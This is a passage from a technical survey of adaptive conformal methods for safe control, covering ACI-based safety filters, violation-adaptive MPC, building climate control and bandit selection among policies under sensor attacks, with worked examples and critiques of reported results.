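The controller needs a bound on the disturbance itself, but a very short spike can be high and still add little to the integral. Cherenson and Panagou rule this out by assuming that the disturbance changes at a rate of at most L. A disturbance that peaks at D then takes at least D/L seconds to fall to zero, so the area under its curve includes a triangle of size D²/(2L). If the threshold q covers the score, it follows that

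D ≤ √(2Lq).

When the horizon T is too short to contain the whole triangle, the bound is q/T + LT/2 instead.

For example, with a horizon of half a second, L = 4 m/s³ and q = 0.2 m/s, the controller must guard against a disturbance of 1.26 m/s², although a steady disturbance of only 0.4 m/s² would produce the same score. A larger L makes the bound even looser. If L is too small, the true disturbance can exceed the bound even on steps where the threshold covers the score. The engineer therefore has to know how fast the disturbance can change instead of how large it is.

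Each score arrives a full horizon late, so the method keeps a separate threshold for each step of the horizon and uses them in rotation. With a horizon of ten steps, the score for a threshold's last prediction arrives before the method uses that threshold again. The summing argument therefore holds for each threshold separately, and so for their average, but the method updates each threshold only once every ten steps.

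Cherenson and Panagou tested the method on a simulated quadcopter that had five seconds to fly 9 metres through changing wind. It had to pass through a narrow gap between two spherical obstacles and avoid a third. A neural network learned the unmodelled forces during the flight, and a tube MPC controller planned ten steps ahead, 20 times a second. The target miss rate was 10%.

The bound contained the true disturbance 98.77% of the time while the network was learning, and the quadcopter fitted through the gap. When learning was turned off, the network's errors grew and the bound grew with them. The bound contained the true disturbance 94.0% of the time, but the safety margin was too wide for the quadcopter to pass through the gap. In a third test, the bound came from a disturbance observer, which estimates the disturbance from the measured motion. This bound contained the true disturbance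 only half the time, and the quadcopter hit an obstacle.

The paper presents one flight for each case, with only about 100 steps per flight. Each of the ten thresholds therefore received nine or ten updates, far too few for a long-run guarantee to explain the result. The simulated wind force also included Gaussian noise. Unless the simulation smooths this noise, it has no maximum rate of change and breaks the assumption behind L. The frozen-network flight shows the bound responding correctly to a worse model, but it also shows that a correct bound can leave the controller unable to proceed.

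### Deciding when to hand over control

A safety filter lets a task policy act until its next action looks unsafe, and then hands control to a more cautious policy. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use ACI to decide when to hand over. Their filter, ACoFi, works from camera images. A learned function, V, estimates how close the system will come to failure if the cautious policy takes over now. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. A second function, Q, estimates this for the case where the system takes a given action before the cautious policy takes over.

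After each action, the filter uses the next image to compute an updated estimate R of how safe that action was. The score is max(Q − R, 0), so it counts only errors where Q overestimated safety. The filter allows a task action only if its Q exceeds the current threshold q(t) by a small margin. An unbounded set is not a problem here, because it only makes the filter hand over control.

In the long run, task actions are guaranteed to lead to a state with V below the chosen safety level on at most a fraction α of all steps. The fraction among task actions alone can be higher. If α is 0.2 and the task policy acts on half the steps, up to 40% of its actions could lead to such a state. The guarantee also applies to the learned V, which may be wrong, and it does not certify the cautious policy.

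In the first experiment, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, which its task policy ignored. In some tests, the researchers randomly changed the car's speed by up to 100%, its steering by up to the full steering input, or both. They compared ACoFi with a filter that used a fixed threshold, setting α to 0.2 and γ to 0.05. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A step counts as unsafe if V was below the chosen level.

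| Test conditions | Unsafe steps: no filter | Unsafe steps: fixed threshold | Unsafe steps: ACoFi | Cautious steps: fixed threshold | Cautious steps: ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps in every test, but it also used the cautious policy more often. A fixed filter with a higher threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement.

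The second experiment gives better evidence for adaptation. A simulated car had to reach randomly placed goals while avoiding fixed and movable obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps. With α = 0.2, ACoFi had 36 unsafe steps and the fixed filter had 140, even though ACoFi used the cautious policy slightly less often (424 steps per run, compared with 435). The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, but only about 1.2 with either one. Lowering α to 0.1 reduced ACoFi's unsafe steps to 20 and its goals per run to 0.8.

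Cao and Bansal identify a flaw in ACoFi's score. Q and R both come from functions trained on the same world model, a learned simulator that predicts future observations. If the simulator is wrong, Q and R can match and both be wrong. To test this, they simulated a car entering a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. ACoFi's threshold did not adapt, and the car hit an obstacle.

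Their own filter compares the state that the world model predicted with the state that an encoder, another learned network, infers from the new image. It applies ACI to the distance between the two states to set a radius, and searches within that radius for the least safe state. In the slippery zone, this distance rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested four filters on a robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded trajectories. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato from the dustpan, their filter prevented most of the failures and ACoFi prevented few. When camera images were delayed, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs. The encoder is not a fully independent check because it uses the world model's prediction as one of its inputs. Cao and Bansal state that their filter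 gives no formal guarantee of safety.

### Counting severe misses more heavily

ACI responds in the same way to an outcome just outside the set and to one that wrecks the machine. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this severity-blindness. Their controller also uses a safety function h that is negative when the state breaks a constraint. A learned model predicts h for the next state, and the planner accepts only inputs for which the prediction is at least q(t). Each violation has a cost c between 0 and 1, and the update replaces miss(t) with

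L(t) = miss(t) · (1 + βc(t)),

where β sets how strongly the controller responds to severe violations. With β = 0, the method is ordinary ACI.

The same summing argument shows that the average of L tends to α. If h is negative when its prediction was at least q(t), the prediction error exceeds q(t), so every violation is also a miss. In the long run, the violation rate is at most α and the average cost per step is at most α/β. An engineer can choose α to limit how often violations occur and then β to limit the harm they do.

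Wu and colleagues used γ = 0.01 and β = 100 in most of their experiments. With α = 0.1, a violation of cost 0.05 lowers α(t) by 0.059, compared with 0.009 under ordinary ACI. A violation of cost 0.3 would lower it from 0.1 to about −0.21, and the margin would stay at its maximum, a known limit on the prediction error, for about 210 covered steps.

The proof assumes that the planner can always find an acceptable input, even at this maximum margin. To ensure this, Wu and colleagues suggest a recovery action such as emergency braking or hovering. But a car already too close to an obstacle may have no such action.

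They tested the method on four simulated systems whose dynamics changed over time: an oscillator, a pendulum, a car in a valley and a six-dimensional weather-like model. In each, the task rewarded the controller for approaching or breaking the constraints. Each run lasted 10,000 steps. With α = 0.1 and ten random seeds, the cost-aware version had fewer and less costly violations than ordinary ACI and conformal PID control on all four systems, but slightly worse task performance. The table shows some results for the car, where a lower task score is better.

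| Method | Target α | Violation rate | Average cost | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACI | 0.5 | 23.37% | 0.02081 | −0.00217 |
| Ordinary ACI | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −0.00206 |
| Ordinary ACI | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −0.00194 |
| Cost-aware | 0.5 | 4.85% | 0.00410 | −0.00202 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −0.00191 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −0.00188 |

At the same α, the cost-aware version has far fewer violations than ordinary ACI, but its extra penalty also lowers the target miss rate. In the long run, that target is α/(1 + βc̄), where c̄ is the average cost of a miss. Ordinary ACI with α = 0.01 had a lower violation rate, a lower average cost and a better task score than the cost-aware version with α = 0.1. These results come from a single random seed, but they suggest that a stricter target alone could have given much of the improvement on this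 task.

The cost-aware version adds a separate limit on cost. With α = 0.1 and β = 100, this limit is 0.001, and the observed average was 0.00079. This version can also recover faster after a severe violation. In one excerpt from the oscillator runs, with α = 0.5, it returned to within the limits after one violation, whereas ordinary ACI had ten violations over the same period. Both versions adapt only to prediction misses, whereas Shi and Jones's controller, DAD-MPC, adapts to constraint violations.

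## Resizing the uncertainty set from constraint violations

A prediction miss may do no harm, while a perfectly accurate prediction does not stop a room from being too cold. Shi and Jones's disturbance-adaptive MPC (DAD-MPC) therefore counts only the steps on which the state breaks its constraints. The engineer chooses a target violation rate α, such as 20% of steps, and after each step the controller updates

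α(t) = α(t−1) + γ(α − v(t)),

This is the ACI update with v(t), which is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, in place of miss(t).

The value of α(t) sets the size of the disturbance set that the planner guards against. When α(t) is 1 or above, the set contains only zero, so the controller plans for no disturbance. When it is 0 or below, the set is all of W, an outer bound on the disturbance that the engineer has to know. Between 0 and 1, the set is a box based on recorded residuals. With 1,000 residuals and α(t) = 0.3, each side of the box extends to the 701st smallest residual.

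Summing the updates, as for ACI, gives

(v(1) + … + v(t)) / t = α + (α(0) − α(t)) / (γt).

Because this identity is exact, the average violation rate stays at or below α at every step if and only if α(t) never falls below its starting value. Any fixed lower bound on α(t) is enough for the weaker, long-run guarantee.

ACI's lower limit holds automatically, because an unbounded set makes a miss impossible. But a controller that guards against the largest possible disturbance can still violate its constraints if the state is already too far outside them to return in one step, so DAD-MPC needs a separate way to stop the violations.

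### A way back inside the constraints

The variable α(t) works like a bank balance. A violation costs γ(1 − α) and a safe step earns γα, so with a 20% target, four safe steps pay for one violation. The engineer sets a minimum balance, α_low. The number of violations that the controller can still afford is then

(α(t) − α_low) / (γ(1 − α)), rounded down.

The number of violations the controller is allowed determines how far it lets the state stray. Before deployment, the engineer computes a set S₁ of states from which some input will bring the next state inside both the constraints and S₁, whatever the disturbance in W. The next set, S₂, contains the states from which some input is certain to lead into S₁, and further sets are computed outwards in the same way. If the controller is allowed k violations, it must choose an input that keeps the next state in Sₖ, or in the largest computed set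 if the engineer has computed fewer than k sets. If it is allowed none, the next state must satisfy the constraints.

In the water-tank example, the pump changes the level by at most 0.5 per step and the limits are −1 and +1. Suppose the outer bound on the disturbance is 0.2. From a level of 1.3, the pump can bring the planned level down to 0.8, and the disturbance can then raise it to at most 1.0. S₁ therefore runs from −1.3 to 1.3. Each further set extends 0.3 further on both sides than the one before, because the pump can move the level by 0.5 and the disturbance can undo 0.2 of that.

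| Violations the controller can afford | Range allowed for the next level | Steps to return from the edge of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 to 1.0 | none |
| 1 | −1.3 to 1.3 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.6 to 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | −1.9 to 1.9 | 3 |

Suppose the controller is allowed three violations and the level goes to 1.9, which is the first. The level then falls to at most 1.6 and then at most 1.3, which may be the second and third violations. The next step brings it back to 1.0 or below, by which time the controller may have used all three.

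α(t) never falls below α_low or its starting value, whichever is lower. If α starts at α_low, the guarantee holds at every step. A higher start allows some extra violations, so the guarantee holds only in the long run. With α(0) = 0.2, α_low = 0 and γ = 0.1, the controller can have two extra violations over the whole run.

The proof does not use the box of recorded residuals, so the bound on violations holds even if the box is far too small or far too large, although the controller then performs worse. The proof does require that W contain every disturbance, that the controller measure the state exactly, and that a set S₁ exist. The tank has no such set if the assumed disturbance is stronger than the pump, so the engineer can make W larger than necessary, but not arbitrarily large.

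### Two earlier ways of counting violations

The nested sets come from an earlier method. In 2012, Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues, in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, compared the number of violations so far, V(t), with the number allowed, αt. Where an ordinary chance constraint always limits the probability of a violation at the next step to α, theirs limits it to

β(t) = α + αt − V(t), kept between α and 1.

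With a 20% target, for example, a controller that has had 2 violations in 12 steps was allowed 2.4, so it can add the unused 0.4 to the next step's 0.2 and take a 60% risk of a violation at that step. Enforcing this limit requires knowing the distribution of the disturbance. A second version needs only the outer bound W. It puts no limit on the risk at the next step if one more violation would keep the total within the target, and otherwise guards against every disturbance in W.

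Korda and colleagues compared these methods over 1,000 simulated steps with a 20% violation target, measuring cost relative to an unconstrained regulator. The relative cost was 2.45 for the version that knew the distribution, 3.64 for an ordinary chance constraint, and 13.77 for fixed robust MPC. The chance constraint produced violations on only 2.7% of steps, leaving most of its allowance unused. The version that used only W had violations on 19.2% of steps, but its relative cost was still 5.64 because it repeatedly had to return deep inside the permitted range to guarantee that it could satisfy the constraint later.

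A year later, Oldewurtel, Sturzenegger and colleagues, in *Adaptively Constrained Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Closed-Loop Constraint Satisfaction*, adapted the margin h by which the plan stays inside a constraint:

h(t) = h(t−1) · [1 − (α − Y(t))/c],

where Y(t) is the violation rate so far and c is a constant. With α = 0.1 and c = 0.7, a violation rate of 15% makes the margin grow by about 7% per step.

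The paper's analysis assumes that the controller can cancel the last disturbance and move every state variable to any value in a single step. This requires at least as many inputs as state variables, but the test building has three temperatures and one heater. Even under this assumption, the paper gives an argument but no rigorous proof that the violation rate converges to the target. In a simulated month with a 10% target, the rate did converge within days.

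Counting safe steps caused a problem in the same simulations. When Oldewurtel and colleagues lowered the minimum temperature from 21 °C to 12 °C at night, the violation rate at first overshot its target by more than half. A room is very unlikely to cool to 12 °C overnight, so every night counted as a run of safe steps and reduced the margin without testing it. The overshoot was much smaller when they changed the margin only when the plan was exactly at the edge of the margin.

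### The cost at each target

Shi and Jones tested DAD-MPC on the simulated system that Korda and colleagues had used. One of its two state variables must stay between 0 and 12, and most of the cost is the square of that variable, so the cost is lowest at the lower limit. The unconstrained regulator drives the variable toward that limit and violates the constraints on 49% of steps. Shi and Jones ran every method with the same 1,000 disturbances. The table shows each method's cost divided by the regulator's.

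| Method | Target 0% | Target 10% | Target 20% | Target 30% | Target 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD-MPC, long-run promise | 12.89 | 2.46 | 1.69 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| DAD-MPC, promise at every step | 12.89 | 2.79 | 1.82 | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| 2012 method, known distribution | 12.89 | 4.08 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| 2012 method, outer bound only | 12.89 | 9.37 | 5.16 | 2.99 | 1.59 |
| 2013 method | 23.42 | 6.86 | 1.98 | 1.68 | 1.23 |
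| Fixed robust MPC | 12.46 | 12.46 | 12.46 | 12.46 | 12.46 |

At the 20% target, the two DAD-MPC variants violated constraints on 19.6% and 19.1% of steps. Their cost was lower than that of the 2012 method when it was given the distribution, and about a third that of the version given only the outer bound. That version switches between no margin and the largest one, whereas DAD-MPC can settle on a size in between.

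This system makes violations unusually valuable, because its ideal operating point lies on the constraint. Since the disturbances came from one fixed distribution, the test shows that the controller can find a suitable margin without knowing the distribution, but not that it can follow one that drifts. The test barely covered recovery from violations, because the rule requiring a safe next step was active only at the start of the every-step variant.

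Shi and Jones also tested the controller with a wrong model, changing every entry of A and B by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. The disturbance then included a model error that depended on the state and input. For the outer bound, they used 1.5 times the largest calibration residual. Both variants met their guarantees in all 30 trials, at costs similar to those with the exact model. The guarantee depends on the outer bound containing every disturbance. Shi and Jones confirmed afterwards that it had, but an engineer who picks the factor of 1.5 in advance cannot make that check.

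The step size γ did not affect whether the guarantees held, but it had a large effect on cost. If γ is too small, the set shrinks slowly and the controller remains too cautious for much of the run. If γ is too large, the state jumps between the nested sets as the controller alternates between being too cautious and not cautious enough. Shi and Jones set γ by hand to half the target rate for most of the results in the table, and left a better tuning rule to future work.

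### Learning only from failures

With a target of zero, a safe step leaves α(t) unchanged and a violation lowers it, so the disturbance set can never shrink. In the simulation, both variants started with the whole of W and kept it for all 1,000 steps. Their cost of 12.89 was slightly higher than that of fixed robust MPC. The full set was the right choice because the disturbances could reach its edge. But if they had never exceeded a third of that size, the controller would still have guarded against all of W, even though it could have computed residuals at every step showing that the disturbances were smaller.

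With a positive target, the controller reduces its margin until violations occur at the target rate or no margin is left. It therefore treats the target as a rate to reach as well as a limit. A very low target doesn't solve this problem, because violations become too rare to learn from. A car that makes ten decisions a second, with a target of one violation per million steps, would violate a constraint about once every 28 hours. The road and the weather would change many times before it had enough violations to judge its margin.

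This way of learning suits constraints where each violation does little harm and the system can recover. Besides comfort in buildings, Shi and Jones mention fatigue in wind turbines, where damage builds up gradually. Collisions are unsuitable because they cause harm, and also because the nested sets rely on the system following the same equations outside its constraints as inside them, which a robot that has just hit a wall does not do.

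An engineer can avoid this problem by placing the constraint well short of the dangerous level. If the tank overflows at 1.5, the limits of −1 and +1 can serve as warning levels. The engineer then uses only S₁, which keeps the level at or below 1.3 for every disturbance in W. The controller can learn from crossings of the warning level without the tank overflowing. But the outer bound provides all the protection against overflow, as in ordinary robust control, and adaptation only affects how often the tank runs above the warning level.

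### Buildings

S₁ is hard to compute for a real building because the weather and the occupants keep changing and engineers model buildings in many different ways. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Shi, Salzmann and Jones, 2024) instead uses the building's existing thermostat control as a backup. It takes over from the adaptive controller when α(t) falls to zero or the temperature leaves a wide range, such as 15 to 30 °C.

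The proof no longer needs an outer bound on the disturbance. It assumes that any long enough period under the backup, starting within the wide range, has an average violation rate of at most α. If this is true of every period of at least m steps, the average violation rate after t steps, starting from α(0) = 0, is at most

α + (1 − α)(m + 1)/t.

For a slow building that needs 12 hours, or 48 steps of 15 minutes, a 5% violation target allows a violation rate of up to 8.5% after two weeks. The assumption is reasonable for a heating system with spare capacity, but it fails if the boiler breaks down or the weather is colder than the system was designed for.

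Shi and colleagues simulated a house in Brussels, a school in Copenhagen and an office floor in Chicago during their two weeks of peak heating. They repeated each run five times with different sensor noise. The table shows the average energy saved compared with the default thermostat and the share of steps outside the comfort range.

| Building | Energy saved, 1.25% target | Energy saved, 5% target | Energy saved, no margin | Violations, 5% target | Violations, no margin |
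|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 29.0% | 30.1% | 32.1% | 4.5% | 19.9% |
| School | 8.9% | 11.2% | 14.4% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Office floor | 23.0% | 27.1% | 29.7% | 4.8% | 18.0% |

Most of the energy saving comes from planning ahead, since even the strictest violation target keeps most of it. Allowing violations on 5% of steps instead of 1.25% adds 1 to 4 percentage points to the saving. Adaptation mainly helps by removing about three quarters of the violations that occur when the planner has no margin, and it reduces the energy saving by only 2 to 3 points.

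The researchers then ran the controller in an occupied 600-square-metre lecture hall in Lausanne. Over six summer days, the temperature was outside the comfort range on 5.0% of steps, matching the 5% target. The hall used 20.5% less energy per hour than it did under its default controller on four days with similar weather. Part of this saving is probably because the default setting cooled the hall to 23 °C, although the comfort range extended to 25 °C.

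Like ordinary ACI, the method does not account for how severe each violation is. At the 5% target, the house accumulated 0.03 kelvin-hours outside its comfort range (the size of each deviation multiplied by its duration), while the school accumulated 0.88. Shi and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no signal with one that reflects severity.

As with ACI, a long mild period leaves the controller slow to react, but here α(t) can also keep rising above 1. With the 5% target and the step size of 0.5 used in the simulations, two weeks without a violation would raise α(t) from 0 to 33.6. If the weather then turned so cold that every step was a violation, the controller would take 69 steps, or about 17 hours, to add any margin. In one two-week trial in mild weather, the lecture hall's violation rate stayed below its target, and the controller ended up running with no margin.

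### Adapting a decision from any bounded loss

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, generalize the update to any number λ that makes a controller bolder or more cautious. It might be the weight on keeping away from people, or the speed of a conveyor belt. After each decision, the controller observes a loss ℓ(t) between 0 and 1 and sets

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + γ(ε − ℓ(t)),

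where ε is the target average loss and a higher λ means bolder decisions. There need not be an uncertainty set at all.

As before, the guarantee needs something that stops losses from accumulating. Lekeufack and colleagues call a family of decisions eventually safe if there is a value λ_safe and a number of steps K such that keeping λ at or below λ_safe for K steps always brings the average loss over those steps down to ε or less. The average loss after t steps is then at most

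ε + [(λ(1) − λ_safe)/γ + K] / t, for t of at least K.

ACI's unbounded set meets the condition in one step, and the thermostat in the building study plays a similar role over a longer period. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) uses the same condition and bound for several agents with control barrier functions. The condition is a substantial assumption for a robot among people, because a pedestrian can walk into a stopped robot.

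A graded loss lets the controller learn before anything goes wrong. Suppose the loss is 1 in a collision and falls gradually to 0 at a distance of 3 metres. Near misses then make the robot more cautious, and collisions can take up at most a fraction ε of steps in the long run. This guarantee is still weak, because with ε = 0.01 and ten decisions a second, it allows one step in collision every ten seconds on average.

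Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a factory robot picking items from a conveyor belt, a task where some failures can be tolerated. A faster belt brings more items but also more failed grasps. With a target failure rate of 5%, the method did as well, averaged over 1,000 runs, as a controller that knew in advance which speed would give that rate.

Their pedestrian test used a recorded video of a crowded crossing, with a simulated robot moving through it. The loss was the negative of the distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres. At the three larger step sizes, the robot crossed without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner that steered around ACI prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and had a collision at every step size tested. It enlarged its sets after wrong predictions about people far from the robot's path, and sometimes left the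 robot with no way through.

The new method also had a collision at the smallest step size. The robot's average distance from the nearest person in that run was 3.3 metres, well above the target.

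## Choosing among policies prepared for different perturbations

Lekeufack and colleagues use losses to adjust a single number, but a controller can also use reward to choose among whole policies. The engineer trains several in advance, perhaps one for calm conditions and others for weak and strong attacks. During operation, the controller learns which one gets the most reward, without needing to estimate the size of the perturbation. CARRL varies the behaviour of one network by changing ε, whereas separately trained policies can differ in more than how cautious they are.

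In 2024, *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* introduced PROTECTED, a method of this kind that defends against attacks on a controller's measurements. It divides operation into episodes of H steps, each with a fresh start. The controller picks a policy before each episode, and the attacker may change its attack every time. PROTECTED is designed for low regret over T episodes, which means collecting nearly as much reward as the best fixed policy for the attacks that occurred, even if they were weak or absent.

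### Why the controller cannot compete with every policy

Ideally, this comparison would cover every possible policy, but the paper proves that no algorithm can then guarantee regret below a polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps multiplied by T^α, for any α below 1.

The proof uses a task that resembles a combination lock. The system starts in a good state. At each step, one of two actions keeps it there, and the other sends it to a bad state it cannot leave. The controller gets a reward of 1 if the system is still in the good state at the last step, and no other reward. The attacker replaces every measurement with the same meaningless reading, so the controller can only try a sequence of H actions and find out at the end whether the whole sequence was right.

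The proof assumes that the right action can differ from step to step, which gives 2^H possible sequences, or about a million for 20 steps. An algorithm with the regret bound above would find a good sequence in a number of episodes polynomial in H, which blind search cannot do.

This attack makes states with very different consequences look identical. A small sensor error might not have this effect in a system where nearby states behave alike. The paper does not settle whether a better result is possible in such a system.

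### Letting reward decide

PROTECTED therefore measures its performance only against the best of n prepared policies. Choosing among them is a bandit problem because the controller observes only the reward of the policy it ran. PROTECTED uses EXP3, an established bandit algorithm that works even when an opponent chooses the rewards.

EXP3 gives each policy a probability, starting with equal ones, and draws a policy at random for each episode. If the policy it ran had probability p and earned a return of R, EXP3 adds R/p to that policy's running total and nothing to the others. Each policy's next probability is proportional to

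exp(η · running total),

where η is the step size. Dividing by p compensates for the fact that EXP3 runs some policies less often, so each total grows on average at the rate of that policy's true return.

For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, η is 0.1 and there are five policies. If the first policy chosen earns 0.9, its total becomes 4.5 and its probability rises from 20% to 28%. If it had earned only 0.3, its probability would still have risen, to 22.5%. A single episode is therefore weak evidence of a policy's quality, and better policies become more probable than the others only because their totals grow faster.

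If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is H. EXP3 then guarantees an expected average regret per episode of at most

2H √(n log n / T),

where log is the natural logarithm. With five policies, this exceeds H for the first 32 episodes, so it guarantees nothing. It falls below a tenth of the maximum return after about 3,200 episodes.

| Prepared policies | Episodes until the bound is 10% of the maximum | Episodes until it is 1% |
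|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,300 | 132,000 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 322,000 |
| 7 | 5,400 | 545,000 |

Suppose each episode is a drone flight that earns 1 if the drone lands and 0 if it crashes, and one of the five policies never crashes under the current attack. Regret is then the number of crashes, and the bound allows about 320 in the first 3,200 flights. EXP3 may do much better than its bound, but it starts by choosing at random. If the other four policies always crash, the first flight has a four in five chance of crashing. Even a controller that discarded a policy after one crash would crash twice on average before finding the safe one. Comparing policies by reward requires running them, so this approach suits tasks where a failed episode does little harm.

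EXP3 also adapts slowly when conditions change, because it compares policies by their accumulated reward. Suppose a bold policy earns 0.9 per episode in calm weather and 0.2 in a storm, while a cautious one earns 0.7 and 0.6. After 1,000 calm episodes, the bold policy's total is ahead by about 200. In a storm the cautious policy gains 0.4 per episode on the bold one, so it needs roughly 500 stormy episodes to catch up. A controller that ran the bold policy throughout those 1,500 episodes would have no regret, because either policy would have earned 1,000 in total.

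The division into episodes is a further restriction. A simulated robot is reset before each episode, but a building or a ship carries its state over from one policy to the next. A policy may therefore get a low return because the system was already in a bad state when it took over. EXP3 also does not respond to a change in conditions during an episode until that episode ends.

### Preparing a small set

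EXP3's regret bound compares the controller only with the policies in the set, so a controller with a poor set can have low regret and still perform badly. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* measures how poor a set is by its gap, the most by which a policy outside the set could beat every policy in it under the same attack. Adding the gap to EXP3's bound gives a limit on the average regret against all policies. A larger set can reduce the gap but takes longer to search.

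A policy is redundant, or dominated, if a random mixture of the policies in the set does at least as well against every attack. The table gives an example with invented returns.

| Policy | No attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 2 |
| Cautious | 3 | 8 |
| Intermediate | 7 | 6 |
| Weak intermediate | 6 | 4 |

Choosing between the bold and cautious policies with equal probability earns 6.5 without an attack and 5 with one, so the weak intermediate policy is redundant. The stronger intermediate policy earns the most if the attacker strikes in 43% to 67% of episodes, although it is not the best policy either with or without an attack. At an attack rate of 54%, it earns 6.5 on average, while the bold and cautious policies each earn about 5.7.

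PROTECTED builds the set one policy at a time. It trains a new policy together with an attacker, repeating these steps:

1. Find the policy already in the set that does best against the current attacker.
2. Adjust the attacker to widen the new policy's lead over that one.
3. Adjust the new policy to earn more against the attacker.

The attacker in this loop looks for conditions that the existing policies handle badly and a new one could handle well, rather than conditions that do the most damage. Once the largest possible lead is at most δ, the gap is also at most δ, and the search can stop. The paper proves that an exact version of this search always stops. The practical version has no such guarantee because it uses neural networks and approximate optimization.

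Some tasks need an enormous set of policies to eliminate the gap. In the paper's example, each step has one of two states, chosen at random, and the controller earns 1 for the action that matches the state. The attacker either reports the state correctly or swaps the two. An episode of H steps has 2^H possible patterns of swaps, and any set of fewer than 2^H policies has a gap of at least 1/4. But the maximum return is H, so for 20 steps this minimum gap is only about 1% of the maximum return. A perfect set can therefore be impractical, but the example does not rule out a small set that is good enough.

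### Results on simulated robots

The researchers tested PROTECTED on four walking and running robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They prepared five policies for each robot and compared them with three single policies trained for the worst case. The strongest attack, PA-AD, was a learned one. Each score is the median agent's average over 50 episodes, out of 21 trained agents.

| Robot | No attack: best rival | No attack: PROTECTED | PA-AD: best rival | PA-AD: PROTECTED |
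|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,289 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

The tests also included random noise and two other attacks. PROTECTED scored highest in 19 of the 20 combinations of robot and condition, but its lead under PA-AD on Hopper and HalfCheetah was smaller than the standard deviation between episodes. The paper's appendix gives lower medians under PA-AD for Walker2d (4,239) and Ant (4,273). These medians and their standard deviations exactly match the best runs of a rival method in the same table, so they are probably copying errors.

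Against a fixed attacker, the controller found its best policy within 800 episodes. EXP3's regret bound at that point is still 20% of the maximum return, so the algorithm did better than its guarantee. But the scores in the table cover only 50 episodes, so they appear to leave out most of the return lost during the search.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the policies themselves. Letting EXP3 choose among the three rival policies raised the score for Ant under PA-AD only from 3,164 to 3,246, well short of PROTECTED's 4,312. The rivals' best training runs were sometimes as good as PROTECTED's, but their typical runs were worse. Training several deliberately different policies may make it more likely that at least one turns out well.

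In another test on Ant, the attacker switched PA-AD on and off, either at random or in periods of 100 to 1,000 episodes. PROTECTED's probabilities shifted with the attacks, and its average reward stayed above that of two rivals. This does not show how much shifting the probabilities contributed, because PROTECTED already outperformed both rivals with the attack and without it. Three policies were enough to beat the rivals on all four robots, and seven did better than five. Training PROTECTED took about twice as long as training the rival methods.

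### Switching during an episode

An older method can respond within an episode. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, train a hierarchy, MLAH, in which a master policy chooses between a normal sub-policy and one for periods of attack. Each sub-policy has a value function V, which predicts the total reward still to come. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the advantage of a step is

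reward received + V(next state) − V(current state).

If V predicts 10 before a step, the step earns 1, and V predicts 6 afterwards, the advantage is 1 + 6 − 10 = −3, so the step went worse than expected. A run of such steps suggests that the relation between the measurements and the system's state has changed. The master receives only the recent advantages under each sub-policy and can switch sub-policies at every step. All three policies keep learning during operation.

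The master can react only after the agent has earned less than expected, a delay that Havens and colleagues acknowledge. The master also relies on the attacker not corrupting the rewards. If the rewards are corrupted too, neither EXP3 nor the advantages can be used to compare the policies reliably.

To measure the benefit of separate policies, Havens and colleagues first replaced the master with an oracle that always knew whether an attack was under way. Separate policies helped when attacks came in long periods, but hardly at all when attacks were thoroughly mixed with normal steps. When calm periods and attacks each lasted 200 steps on average, the agent with two policies achieved 55% of the normal return during training, compared with 24% for an agent with one. When the attack switched on or off at random with 50% probability at each step, the agent was again under attack half the time,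 but the agent with two policies scored 76% and the agent with one scored 75%.

For a simulated pendulum, a learned master mostly chose different sub-policies during attacks of 5,000 steps than between them. *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Havens and colleagues, 2019) then tested how fast the attacks could alternate. The agent had to reach the centre of a 21-by-21 grid while an attacker sometimes reported its position as a mirror image. One sub-policy learned to reverse the mirroring, moving right when the reported position called for a move left.

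When attacks lasted thousands of steps, rewards were high, but the master sometimes chose the wrong sub-policy and recovered only after a series of poor results. When the intervals fell below 250 steps, these failures became rarer, but typical rewards were lower and more variable. Lee and colleagues suggest that the master could no longer distinguish the two conditions, so both sub-policies learned to handle a mixture of them. The drop in reward was modest because a wrong move in the grid adds only a little time. They note that the drop would be greater in a task where one wrong action is heavily penalized.

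### One policy for many uncertainty sets

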